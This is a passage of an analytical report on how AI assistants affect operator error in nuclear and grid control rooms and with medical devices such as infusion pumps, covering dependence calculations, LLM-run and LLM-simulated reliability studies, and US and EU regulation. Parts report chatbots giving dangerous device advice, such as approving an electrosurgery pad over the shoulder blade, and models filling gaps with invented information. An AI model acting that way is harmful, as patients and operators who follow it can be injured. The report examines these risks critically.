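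The document assistants now in use would affect a different part of the calculation, where analysts count mistakes that leave equipment faulty before an upset begins. Bye calls these type A failures. If a maintenance planner copied a wrong setting from an assistant's summary, the backup pump in the example might fail more often than one time in 100. The operators' error probability would stay the same, so an analysis limited to the control room would miss the effect.

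An estimate can also go out of date. Skogstad and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning may soon behave differently from the one the analyst studied. Operators also react more slowly and become less likely to take control as they come to trust the system, so an error probability measured in the first month may be too low two years later.

### When the operator repeats the assistant's mistake

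A third approach treats the assistant as a second party whose mistakes the operator should catch. THERP's dependence formulas describe people, so applying them to a machine is only an analogy. The analogy is still useful because the formulas account for the most important effect here, that the first mistake makes the second more likely.

Suppose the assistant gives wrong advice 1% of the time. Let *N* be the probability that the operator would fail if the assistant's mistake had no influence, and suppose that this is also 1%. THERP has five levels of dependence:

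| Dependence | Formula | Operator misses the assistant's mistake | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6.0% | 1 in 1,681 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15.1% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the assistant and the operator both fail about once in 200 times, 50 times as often as under independence. A company that multiplied the two error rates, as if the operator were an independent check, would underestimate the risk by that factor.

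The operator's skill makes almost no difference under high dependence. If *N* fell from 1% to 0.1%, the operator would still miss 50.05% of the assistant's mistakes. Reducing dependence to a moderate level, perhaps by having the operator check a separate instrument before acting, would cut joint failures by more than two-thirds.

The table leaves out cases where the assistant is right and the operator fails anyway. If the assistant is wrong with probability *a*, and operators who get right advice still fail with probability *r*, the total under high dependence is:

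*a*(1 + *N*)/2 + (1 − *a*)*r*

When *a* and *N* are both 1%, the first term is about 0.5%. Operators would therefore benefit only if right advice more than halved their error rate, bringing *r* below 0.5%. If the assistant were wrong more than about 2% of the time, it would do harm even if right advice prevented every other error. At the 94% accuracy that Bye mentions, the first term alone would be 3%, three times the operators' error rate without help.

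The result is different for harder tasks, such as the diagnosis that operators get wrong 20% of the time because of stress and lack of time. With the same 94% accuracy and high dependence, wrong advice would lead to failure in 3.6% of all cases. The assistant would help overall if correct advice reduced the error rate from 20% to below about 17%, provided operators had time to read it.

These calculations assume that following wrong advice always causes a failure. In a real plant, a colleague might object or the protection layer might act in time. They also assume that operators working alone would do equally well on the events the assistant gets right and the events it gets wrong, but some events are probably hard for both.

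*PSA Integration*, another page of the same wiki, recommends starting with pessimistic values because there are no measurements. If the assistant still reduces the risk, the analyst can be fairly confident that it helps. This is sensible, but it would rule out many assistants for tasks that crews already do well.

### What could set the level of dependence?

Analysts using SPAR-H judge the dependence between two human actions by whether the same crew performs both, how close together they are in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. An assistant gives its advice shortly before the operator acts, often on a screen at the same desk, and uses the same sensors as the operator. By these criteria, dependence would probably be high unless the operator looked at something the assistant had not used.

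Some evidence for high dependence comes from medicine. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians got 29% of the answers wrong alone and 66% wrong after seeing a wrong answer from the model. With *N* at 29%, high dependence predicts 64.5%. But about half of the increase came from the questions, since physicians working alone also did worse on the ones that the model got wrong. The result makes independence a poor default, though one study of dermatology questions can't set the value for a control room.

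The NRC has developed a different approach to dependence, IDHEAS-DEP, in which the analyst considers how the first failure changes the context of later actions. For an assistant, the analyst could ask whether a wrong diagnosis would stop the crew from looking at the water level or lead them to misread it. Designers would learn more from the answer than from the label "high". The NRC invited public comments on the guidance until 26 January 2026 (*Research Information Letter Report*, 2025). The guidance concerns one human failure after another, so using it for a machine's mistake would again be an analogy.

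The NRC gets data on human performance from experiments with licensed operators at Halden, the SACADA database of training sessions, laboratory studies of novices, and its own simulator experiments. In *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) identify dependence and errors of commission as key gaps in the data. An analyst most needs data on these two things when assessing an assistant that may give wrong advice.

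In the NRC's experiments with students, detection tasks were harder and caused more workload than checking or carrying out a response. An assistant that watched for changes might therefore help, but operators might miss changes it didn't report, and this would become a more important kind of error.

Training could supply some of the missing data. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, a system that deliberately mixes good and bad advice to keep operators active. This would be hard to defend in a live control room, but simulator sessions with planted errors could show how often crews make a mistake with the bad advice and without it, which are the two rates the dependence formulas need.

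### Can a language model do the analysis?

HRA involves a lot of reading and form-filling, so researchers have also tried having a language model do the analysis. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, on a steam generator tube rupture. In this accident, radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The crew must isolate the damaged steam generator, then cool and depressurise the reactor to stop the leak.

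The model first wrote two scenarios from its general knowledge, without any plant documents. One was a simple rupture, and the other added a valve stuck open, a failed relief valve, the loss of instrument air and outside power, and a smaller crew. Hildebrandt and Arigi found both technically coherent, with realistic indications and procedures. But the pressures that triggered two safety functions, 1,865 and 585 psi, may have come from different plant designs.

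The model then used IDHEAS-ECA to analyse its own scenarios. It listed six ways the crew could fail, from not diagnosing the rupture to not stopping the emergency water supply in time. Two experts, Xing and Chang, who had helped write the method, reviewed the result. They had several criticisms:

- The model skipped the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis that the method requires first.
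- It divided the work too finely. Cooling and depressurising affect each other, so analysts usually treat them as one event, which also includes the last two failures on the model's list.
- It counted warning signs from before the reactor trip, although a risk assessment normally credits only the cues named in the procedure.
- It gave some factors a positive effect, which the method doesn't allow.
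- It used "teamwork" for coordination between teams, which this accident doesn't usually need.
- It named "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability.

The second criticism matters for the amount of later work as well as the layout. With six events, an analyst may need to consider the dependence between events in 15 pairs, while the experts' grouping leaves three events and three pairs.

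Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that such an analysis would be unsuitable for safety-critical use, but that models could help with scenarios, first ideas and documentation. The conclusion is fair for this model, though the test was rather harsh. They don't mention giving it the method's manual, which a human analyst would have open, and several of its mistakes concern terms and steps that the manual explains. They also didn't compare its analysis with a person's. Because the model calculated no error probabilities, the study doesn't show how accurate its estimates would be.

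Hildebrandt's follow-up, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (2026), argues that supplying the right documents isn't enough, because a model can retrieve a correct passage and apply it at the wrong stage, or use a general rule as evidence about a particular plant. It proposes dividing the method into small steps, each with required inputs, permitted sources and a human review. If the model needs a procedure nobody has provided, it has to report the gap and stop.

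That requirement would be easy to test. Hildebrandt suggests giving the model a case with a necessary page of the procedure removed, to see whether it requests the page or fills the gap with general knowledge. The proposal includes an illustrative example but no results. Software could confirm that every rating has a source, but a person would still have to decide whether the source supports the rating.

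Hildebrandt also considers having a second AI agent review the first one's work, but warns that agents running on the same model may miss the same errors. Dependence is a problem here too, because two agents that each miss 1% of errors will together miss more than one in 10,000 if they tend to miss the same ones.

### Simulated crews

In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate the operating crews at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a test in 1986. They argue that standard methods concentrate on individual tasks and neglect how members of a team can persuade each other to make a mistake or silence someone who sees the problem.

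Each simulated crew had three agents with different ranks, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Their instructions described what they knew, what they were responsible for, and how likely they were to defer to a superior or stick to a first diagnosis. In every round, the software reported events at the plant, and the agents responded in order of rank. A round represented about ten minutes at Three Mile Island and two minutes at Chernobyl. Another agent then read the conversation and scored it on measures such as the delay before a correct diagnosis, the share of wrong procedural decisions and the suppression of concerns.

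A run passed if every relevant score fell within a range that Xiao and colleagues had taken from historical accounts. Three Mile Island passed in 10 of 23 runs with usable scores, and Chernobyl in 10 of 19. Another eight runs had no usable scores because the scoring agent's output was unreadable. In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the average delay was 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in the real accident.

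This close match is much less impressive than it looks, because a hidden moderator kept the agents near the historical record. After each round, the moderator checked whether the agents had behaved as the real people did at that stage, and privately corrected those that had not. In trial runs without the moderator, agents found the right diagnosis or began the recovery substantially earlier than the real crew. In the final runs, the moderator intervened most often when agents were about to abandon the wrong diagnosis, mainly in rounds 9 to 12. Agents then reached the correct diagnosis between 130 and 140 minutes in every usable run, a spread of one round.

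The moderator also corrected junior agents who challenged their superiors. Xiao and colleagues present the complete suppression of concerns in all 42 usable runs as emerging from the agents' interaction. But the agents had instructions about deference and the moderator discouraged dissent, so their silence is unsurprising. Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the social pressures on a real crew, but those pressures don't depend on knowing how the accident will end.

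Every failed run failed on the same measure, the share of wrong procedural decisions, which ranged from 0 to 100% for both accidents. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring agent and regard the pass rates as lower bounds. They may be right, since the other scores hardly changed. But it is unclear whether the variation came from the scoring or from the crews' behaviour until someone scores the same conversations by hand.

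### Are simulated operators evidence?

The best argument for simulated crews is the scarcity of real ones. Halden had seven crews in 2023, while software can run hundreds of sessions, including accidents too rare to appear in any record. It can also simulate plants that don't exist yet. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) used language model agents to generate data for a control room where one operator runs two or more reactors. The crew has three reactor operators, a fourth operator for the secondary loop and a shift supervisor. Such data could help researchers choose scenarios and notice awkward divisions of work before they recruit anyone.

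However, the trial runs of TEAM-SimHRA suggest that such agents make too few mistakes, since without correction they recovered earlier than the real crew. An analyst who used them to estimate error probabilities would get values too low. The agents' training text probably also included accounts of Three Mile Island, so they may already have known what went wrong. With a new accident, a moderator would have no historical record to enforce.

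Running the simulation more times wouldn't solve this. A thousand runs of one model would give a precise estimate of how that model behaves in the role, but they wouldn't represent a thousand different crews. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model and that others might behave differently.

Simulated operators are especially weak evidence about assistants. The calculation lacks a figure for how often a person repeats a language model's mistake, and the simulation replaces that person with another language model. The two models may have learned the same false fact, and the simulated operator would then accept advice that an experienced person would reject. It might also read a long explanation carefully in a second, while a real operator would skim it and miss the error.

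Researchers could test the method by using simulated crews to predict, in advance, the results of a trial with licensed operators. The accident in the trial would have to be new to the model, and the agents would have to work without a moderator correcting them. If the predictions matched the real crews' errors, both with and without an assistant, analysts would have a reason to use simulated crews for similar events.

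## What changes when the machine is a medical device?

A nurse who sets up an infusion pump is also an operator, but works in very different conditions from a control room crew. Reactor operators train for years on one plant, while a hospital may own several makes of pump, ventilator or dialysis machine, and the people using them change with every shift. A nurse from another ward may have to use an unfamiliar pump at night. Each machine serves one patient, though, so a single mistake usually harms fewer people than one at a reactor.

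### Manuals and alarms

A reactor crew has an approved procedure for an alarm, but a nurse often has only the manufacturer's manual, which may not be near the bed and may not help. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, five of the 12 nurses had trouble because they didn't know how to fit the accessories and found no useful cues on the pump or in its manual. One looked at the manual's diagrams and still couldn't work out the clamp that holds the pump to a pole. Experience with other pumps could also mislead the nurses, who took longer than they should have to switch this one off because the steps differed from those on the devices they knew.

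Alarms are far more frequent in intensive care than in a well-run control room. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, the report of an expert panel, cites a study in which intensive care staff dealt with an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. That is nearly four times what the ISA considers manageable for a control room operator. A nurse with two such patients would face an alarm flood lasting the whole shift.

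Only 36.2% of these alarms, across all devices, pointed to a real problem. Infusion pumps caused 9.6% of the alarms, and only 7.6% of the pump alarms pointed to a real problem. By these figures, one patient's pumps sound about four times an hour, but an alarm needs a response only about once every three hours. Staff who hear this all day start to silence alarms without looking, which is known as alarm fatigue.

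The panel agreed unanimously that the first priority for AI in pumps should be to trigger only the alarms that matter. This would require an alarm filter rather than a chatbot, and it fits the result from the simulated formaldehyde plant, where prioritising alarms was the only change that reduced errors. An assistant that explained every alarm would give a nurse 12 useless explanations for each useful one.

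### Prototypes and tests

Researchers have tested language models on many nursing tasks, but rarely on operating equipment. The review *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing* groups these tests under documentation, decision support, patient education, nurse training and quality management. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

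The closest thing to a copilot for medical devices is a prototype that helps technicians repair them. *Empowering Medical Equipment Sustainability in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) describes an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old. It searches device documents, looks up error codes, reads logs and draws up maintenance schedules. It answers in under ten seconds on average, which its developers consider fast enough for near real-time use in clinics. Technicians can check an answer by trying it on a broken machine on the bench, which nurses can't safely do while a patient is attached.

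Another prototype is for patients who look after their own central catheter, a thin tube that runs from the arm to a large vein near the heart. Its developers combined document search with a finite state machine, a fixed map of a conversation's possible stages and the permitted moves between them. *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* reports that experts found the answers more acceptable with the state machine. The single-centre study assessed the content of the answers but didn't test whether patients then flushed the catheter correctly.

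Advice on settings is a bigger step, and the main study doesn't appear to involve a language model. IntelliLung is an AI system that continuously analyses a patient's breathing and recommends ventilator settings, such as the oxygen level and the number of breaths a minute. According to the protocol, *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the researchers will measure how much of the time the settings staff choose match the recommendations. Agreement is a safe first measure, but it is hard to interpret, because a system adds something only if it sometimes disagrees with staff and is right. The researchers also plan to follow patients for 180 days, though an observational study can't easily show what would have happened if staff had followed the advice.

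*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* sorts possible uses into three tiers. Drafting documents is in the lowest and summarising guidelines in the middle. Ventilator adjustments and drug doses are in the highest, which the framework restricts to supervised research or pilots because mistakes there can be irreversible or leave no time to correct them. Explaining a pump alarm, which isn't among the framework's examples, belongs in the highest tier if the pump is delivering a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure, even though it resembles a middle-tier task in that it only informs the nurse.

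In an early test, Pham and colleagues gave ChatGPT two simulated emergencies and compared its answers with the American Heart Association's guidelines. Its median accuracy was 69% for a cardiac arrest and 42% for a dangerously slow heartbeat, according to *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*. The answers varied a lot from one attempt to the next and often left out critical actions. Current models would almost certainly be much more accurate.

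Nurses want this kind of help. In interviews for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, one nurse compared a language model to having a preceptor (the senior colleague who trains a new nurse) available 24 hours a day. Another called it a "second brain". Everyone interviewed already knew about or used such models, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most nurses.

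### An answer for the wrong pump

Suppose a hospital has two models of syringe pump, A and B, and a nurse's pump sounds an occlusion alarm, meaning something is blocking the line. The pump has been pushing against the blockage, so fluid under pressure has collected in the line. If the nurse clears the blockage without releasing the pressure, that fluid enters the patient all at once. Model B lowers the pressure by itself after the alarm, but on model A the nurse has to release it by hand before clearing the blockage.

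The nurse has a model A and asks the assistant, "The pump says occlusion. What do I do?" The assistant searches both manuals, and the closest match is an instruction in the model B manual to find the kink, straighten the line and press start. The nurse does this, and half a millilitre of the drug enters the vein at once. If the pump was set to 2 millilitres an hour, that is 15 minutes' worth of the drug.

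The assistant correctly summarised a genuine page and cited it. A nurse who opened the page would see that it named model B, but might not know which model was on the pole, especially if the two names differed by one digit. The advice would also seem to work, because the alarm would stop. If the patient's blood pressure jumped a minute later, the staff might not connect the jump with the advice.

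A hospital could easily miss this fault when testing the assistant. Suppose 60% of its pumps are model B and the rest are model A, the assistant always answers from model B's manual, and the two manuals give different instructions for one question in ten. The assistant would score 96% overall, but every mistake would affect the wards with model A, where one answer in ten would be wrong.

Ordinary software could prevent most of these mistakes. The nurse could scan the barcode on the pump, and the software would search only the manual for that model and software version. Without a scan, the assistant would have to ask for the pump's model before answering. The hospital's equipment records would need to be accurate, because a software update can change how a pump behaves without changing its label. A pump that showed the right steps on its own screen would be better still, because nobody would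 need to identify the pump first.

Some faults don't appear in any data. *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator* is a German study of how staff used an additional short check during simulator training. It lists problems that can remain after staff have completed the required ventilator check, including breathing tubes plugged in wrongly, the wrong gas in the oxygen line and a missing hand-ventilation bag. An assistant that read the machine's log might report that the ventilator had passed its test and was ready, but somebody would still have to check the tubes.

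### Where the FDA draws the line

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since December 2016, decision support software that meets four criteria has not legally counted as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The last column of this table applies the criteria to assistants for device users.

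| Criterion | What the software must do | An assistant that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns measured from the body | One that reads a ventilator's airflow curve |
| 2 | Work from medical information, such as test results, guidelines or approved device labelling | One that uses sources nobody can verify |
| 3 | Give a health professional recommendations without directing their judgement | One that tells a patient at home what to do |
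| 4 | Let the professional review the basis of the advice independently | One that advises on an urgent alarm |

Time-critical advice fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. Under the guidance, software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain can go unregulated, but the same software for acute back pain after an injury can't, since the patient may need immediate treatment. Software that raises an alarm for a stroke or sepsis is also a regulated device.

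The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, and cites a 2004 paper. The results in *Stuck on Suggestions* don't support this, but the rule doesn't depend on bias, because a nurse with 30 seconds can't read a manual page, however sceptical they are.

In the FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software for acute care, or software that issues alerts, can still meet all four criteria. The test is how much time the professional has. This is hard to apply to a pump assistant, because a nurse would ask the same question about a blocked line whatever it carries. The nurse may have several minutes if the line carries saline, but very little time if it carries a drug for blood pressure.

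The official also said that a function based on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance suggests this would take a plain description of how the software works, what data it relies on, how it performed in validation, and what patient information is missing. In one of its examples, the software fails the criterion even though it learned from 100,000 cases, partly because users can't see which variables influenced the advice. A model that answered from memory would probably fail for the same reason, while one that displayed the relevant manual page would have a better chance. The FDA may ask for usability tests if it has doubts, but it doesn't make specific recommendations about what they should include.

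It is less clear how the criteria apply to questions about equipment. They cover advice on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, and clearing a blocked pump line isn't obviously any of these. None of the guidance's examples is an assistant that explains how to operate another device. A program that only displayed the manual might not count as a device. But one sold for use with a particular pump might count as an accessory, which US law treats as a device.

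The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the first revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it kept much of the existing policy. The most useful change for developers concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

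The revision also removed urgency from the third criterion but left it in the fourth, so urgent advice can't benefit from the new leniency, even when there is only one sensible option. The second revision, on 29 January, deleted two references to urgency that the FDA had overlooked.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in medical devices in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when it concentrated on mental health. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that many companies expected draft guidance to follow. Instead, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper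 proposes no policy.

The paper rates risk on two scales. One runs from software that only informs people to software that acts by itself, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An assistant that explains pump alarms would be near the bottom of the first scale, and its position on the second would depend on the drug in the pump. As Covington notes, the paper doesn't give the level of evidence needed at each point. It also doesn't make clear which functions count as devices.

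The FDA would evaluate the finished product rather than the language model inside it. This makes sense for pumps, since the mistake in the example came from the search, and a better model might have summarised the wrong page too. But the product can change when the model does. A hospital might test an assistant in March and get different answers in June because another company had updated the model. The FDA asks how device makers could detect such updates and respond to them.

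It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Monitoring works only if somebody recognises the mistakes. If a hospital recorded the surge of drug from the pump as a nursing error, the assistant's maker would never hear about it.

The paper drew more than 500 comments expressing competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal guidance could be years away. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later.

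### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the fourth American criterion. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Advice on ventilator settings could easily fall into one of the two higher classes, even if the doctor could check every step of the reasoning.

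EU guidance excludes software that only stores or transmits data or performs a simple search. A tool that found a manual page by its title would probably stay outside the rules, but one that wrote a new answer from several pages would be harder to describe as a simple search. An assistant designed for one particular pump could also count as an accessory, which the Regulation covers. The European Commission proposed changes to the Regulation in December 2025, and the EU AI Act adds its own duties.

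Both systems depend largely on what the maker intends the software to do. A nurse can ask a general chatbot the same question about the pump, but the chatbot's maker doesn't sell it as a medical product.

### ECRI's warnings

ECRI, a US nonprofit that tests medical equipment, publishes a yearly list of health technology hazards. AI-enabled health technologies ranked first for 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*. The top hazard for 2026 is narrower, the misuse of AI chatbots. *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) mentions people who ask chatbots how to use a medical device, and warns that such questions often seem harmless. In ECRI's tests, models recommended products, or ways of using them, that could injure patients or staff.

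In electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts with an electric current that leaves the patient's body through a large pad on the skin. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade. The chatbot approved, although this would put the patient at risk of burns. The answer could lead to a typical commission error, because it is short and easy to follow, and a patient under anaesthetic can't complain of pain.

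ECRI tested only general chatbots and deliberately left out those built for health care, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI published examples without an error rate, and its experts ranked the hazards by judging which risks need attention, not by counting injuries. The examples show that general chatbots can give dangerous answers, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a specialised assistant would do so.

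Three other entries on the list would affect even a good assistant. Cleaning instructions for many devices are deficient, and an assistant that quoted them would pass on the deficiency. Recall notices for diabetes devices don't always reach users, and the assistant's document store could miss them too. Hospitals are also poorly prepared to lose their computer systems suddenly, and nurses used to an assistant would then have to go back to the manual.

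### Fewer user errors, or one more source of them?

One argument for such help is that the present arrangement works badly. In the pump test, some nurses using manuals got stuck. The expert panel on infusion pumps cites data showing an average of two operational alarms per infusion. Staff resolved about three-quarters of alarms within a minute, but 8% took more than four minutes, or about 16 alarms per 100 infusions. An assistant could shorten some of these long alarms, but perhaps not many, since the nurse may have been with another patient.

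Better instruction can also prevent harm. The paper on the catheter chatbot cites an earlier study in which complications fell from 40% to 15.9% after a programme taught patients to look after their catheters. People rather than a chatbot designed that programme, and other things may have changed too, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many complications come from handling mistakes.

The argument against using an assistant is that it separates the instructions from the device. Manufacturers test a pump with its intended users before it goes on sale, and regulators review the manual along with the machine. An assistant then rewords the manual, perhaps differently each time, for a nurse who may never open the original. Nobody has tested the pump with those reworded instructions. The nurse also has a third source of instructions, besides the manual and colleagues, and must decide which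 to believe when they disagree.

This objection is strong against a general chatbot or any assistant that composes its own steps, but much weaker against one that identifies the pump from its barcode and shows the manufacturer's steps word for word. Such a tool would add few new errors, though it would reproduce every unclear diagram in the manual and do less than nurses in the Chinese interviews hoped for.

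A manufacturer could settle much of the argument by repeating the usual pump test with two groups of nurses, one with the manual and one with the assistant, and including a pump model they had never used. Twelve nurses would be too few to test the assistant. If one of its answers led 5% of nurses to take a dangerous step, there would be a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that none of the 12 would take it. With 60 nurses, that chance would fall to about 5%.

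Some of this testing could take place on a screen. *Simulator development using natural language* describes how clinicians used AI to build Open Vent Sim, which simulates a ventilator, an anaesthesia machine and patients whose lungs respond to the settings. Researchers could use a similar simulator to test whether an assistant's advice on settings helps, but they would need real equipment to find out whether anyone notices a tube in the wrong socket.

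## What do regulators allow?

No nuclear or power grid regulator appears to have banned language model assistants from control rooms or written binding rules specifically for them. Existing rules still apply to the people at the controls and to the equipment an assistant can affect.

Besides binding rules, agencies publish guidance and statements of principle. Guidance describes what an agency thinks companies should do, but it isn't legally binding. Statements of principle only list what regulators consider important. The clearest official sentence about language models and safety decisions comes from voluntary guidance.

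### Binding rules for US reactors

Under Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or the rate of the chain reaction. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and must know about and consent to any use of other equipment that could affect its power.

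An assistant at levels 1 to 4, from finding documents to recommending an action, doesn't conflict with this rule, because the operator still moves the control. Level 5 is less clear. If an operator types Y and the software then moves a control rod, the utility could argue that the operator moved it through a computer, as operators already do on digital panels. That argument would be weaker if the operator had approved 20 commands at once.

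Section 50.59, which requires a licence amendment for some changes to a plant, could also apply. A search tool on an office computer would rarely need an amendment, but a diagnostic assistant in the control room might need one if using it made crews slower than the plant's safety analysis assumes.

### The NRC's search for gaps

In June 2023, the NRC began a study of whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. The guides describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the study, and the NRC published it in October 2024. For each guide, the researchers assessed whether companies could use AI within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave enough guidance on evaluating the AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven.

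Many of the gaps arise because a guide was written on the assumption that a person does the work. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the largest group concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. The regulations are more flexible because most require an action without specifying who or what performs it.

Radiation safety is one of two categories, among the study's eight, that are especially relevant to assistants. A language model could keep track of the radiation safety rules, recommend actions and write reports. The guides imply that only certified professionals may do some of these tasks, so a model could perhaps draft a report but not replace the professional.

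The other category is training. It is unclear whether training should cover only the controls that operators still use if AI took over some of their functions, and whether the AI would need a switch to hand control back. Narrower training would make such a switch much less useful, because operators would be taking over tasks they no longer practised.

The NRC now describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI but says more guidance may help in some areas. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, had earlier called the regulations "fairly flexible", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

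A working group then compared nine ways to fill the gaps. Its five preferred options were all forms of guidance or technical report, such as a desk guide for NRC staff or a single regulatory guide on AI (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). The four least preferred were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking. The group based this ranking on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology.

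Dennis notes that the lack of guidance already makes it hard for both the applicant and the reviewer to judge whether an application is complete. A utility that wanted an assistant in its control room might not know whether to submit results from 100 test questions or from a year of simulator trials.

In November 2025, the NRC promised on its *Artificial Intelligence* web page to do further work on the regulatory framework within 12 months. On 15 September 2026, it held a public workshop on its own uses of AI and its progress on regulatory questions. A year after the promise, the agency's *Super Intelligence* page (an executive order now requires that term for AI) lists the workshop among its achievements, but no new rule or guide for plants.

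The NRC has also worked with two national laboratories on a tabletop exercise, which evaluates an imagined AI system on paper. They presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The exercise covers machine learning that monitors equipment condition, so its findings may have little relevance to a model that writes advice.

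### Binding rules for power grids

Grid companies in the United States must follow NERC's reliability standards. One of them, PER-003, requires companies to staff the main real-time control positions with certified operators. A language model can't be certified, so it can't replace the operator in one of these positions, but the standard doesn't prevent the operator from consulting a model.

NERC's cyber security standards may restrict assistants more. Their strictest requirements depend partly on whether the failure or misuse of a computer could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that reviews tomorrow's outage requests would normally not meet this criterion. One that recommends switching actions during a disturbance is a harder case, because its advice could lead an operator to disconnect the wrong line within seconds. The company could argue that the operator decides whether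 to follow the advice. That argument would be much weaker at level 5, where the assistant sends the command itself.

If the strict requirements applied, the company would have to record the software versions in use and authorise changes to them. That would fit poorly with a language model that its supplier updates every few weeks. *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by the training company HSI, points out that these standards were not written for self-learning or frequently updated AI. It advises utilities to decide who approves a model and how to check its accuracy against the physics of the grid. Grid data also need protection, so even a level 1 search tool can raise security questions if its document store contains network diagrams.

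### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and covers AI specifically. Its high-risk class includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating and water supply. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as one example.

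By this description, a level 1 document search would usually fall outside the class, as would, probably, a level 2 tool that only shortens a shift report. A level 2 tool that decides which alarms an operator sees might fall inside it. At levels 3 and 4, the classification depends on the assistant's intended purpose. An assistant that recommends how to relieve an overloaded line could well count as a safety component, while one that recommends the cheapest generator probably wouldn't. A level 5 assistant that acts to protect equipment would be the clearest case of a safety component. Chemical plants aren't on this list, though an AI safety component in pressure equipment can fall under another part of the Act.

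Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the Act, they should also stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since even physicians trained in AI followed wrong advice. The power to override is more useful, provided the operator has time to find a reason to override. The company that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

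These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. They already apply unless a postponement has become law.

### Guidance from the security agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". "Safety" here means physical safety, not cyber security.

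The agencies give two reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and it can hallucinate and give operators false information. The first applies mainly to level 5 and to systems with no operator. The second applies just as much to advice, since an invented valve position can lead an operator to make a bad decision.

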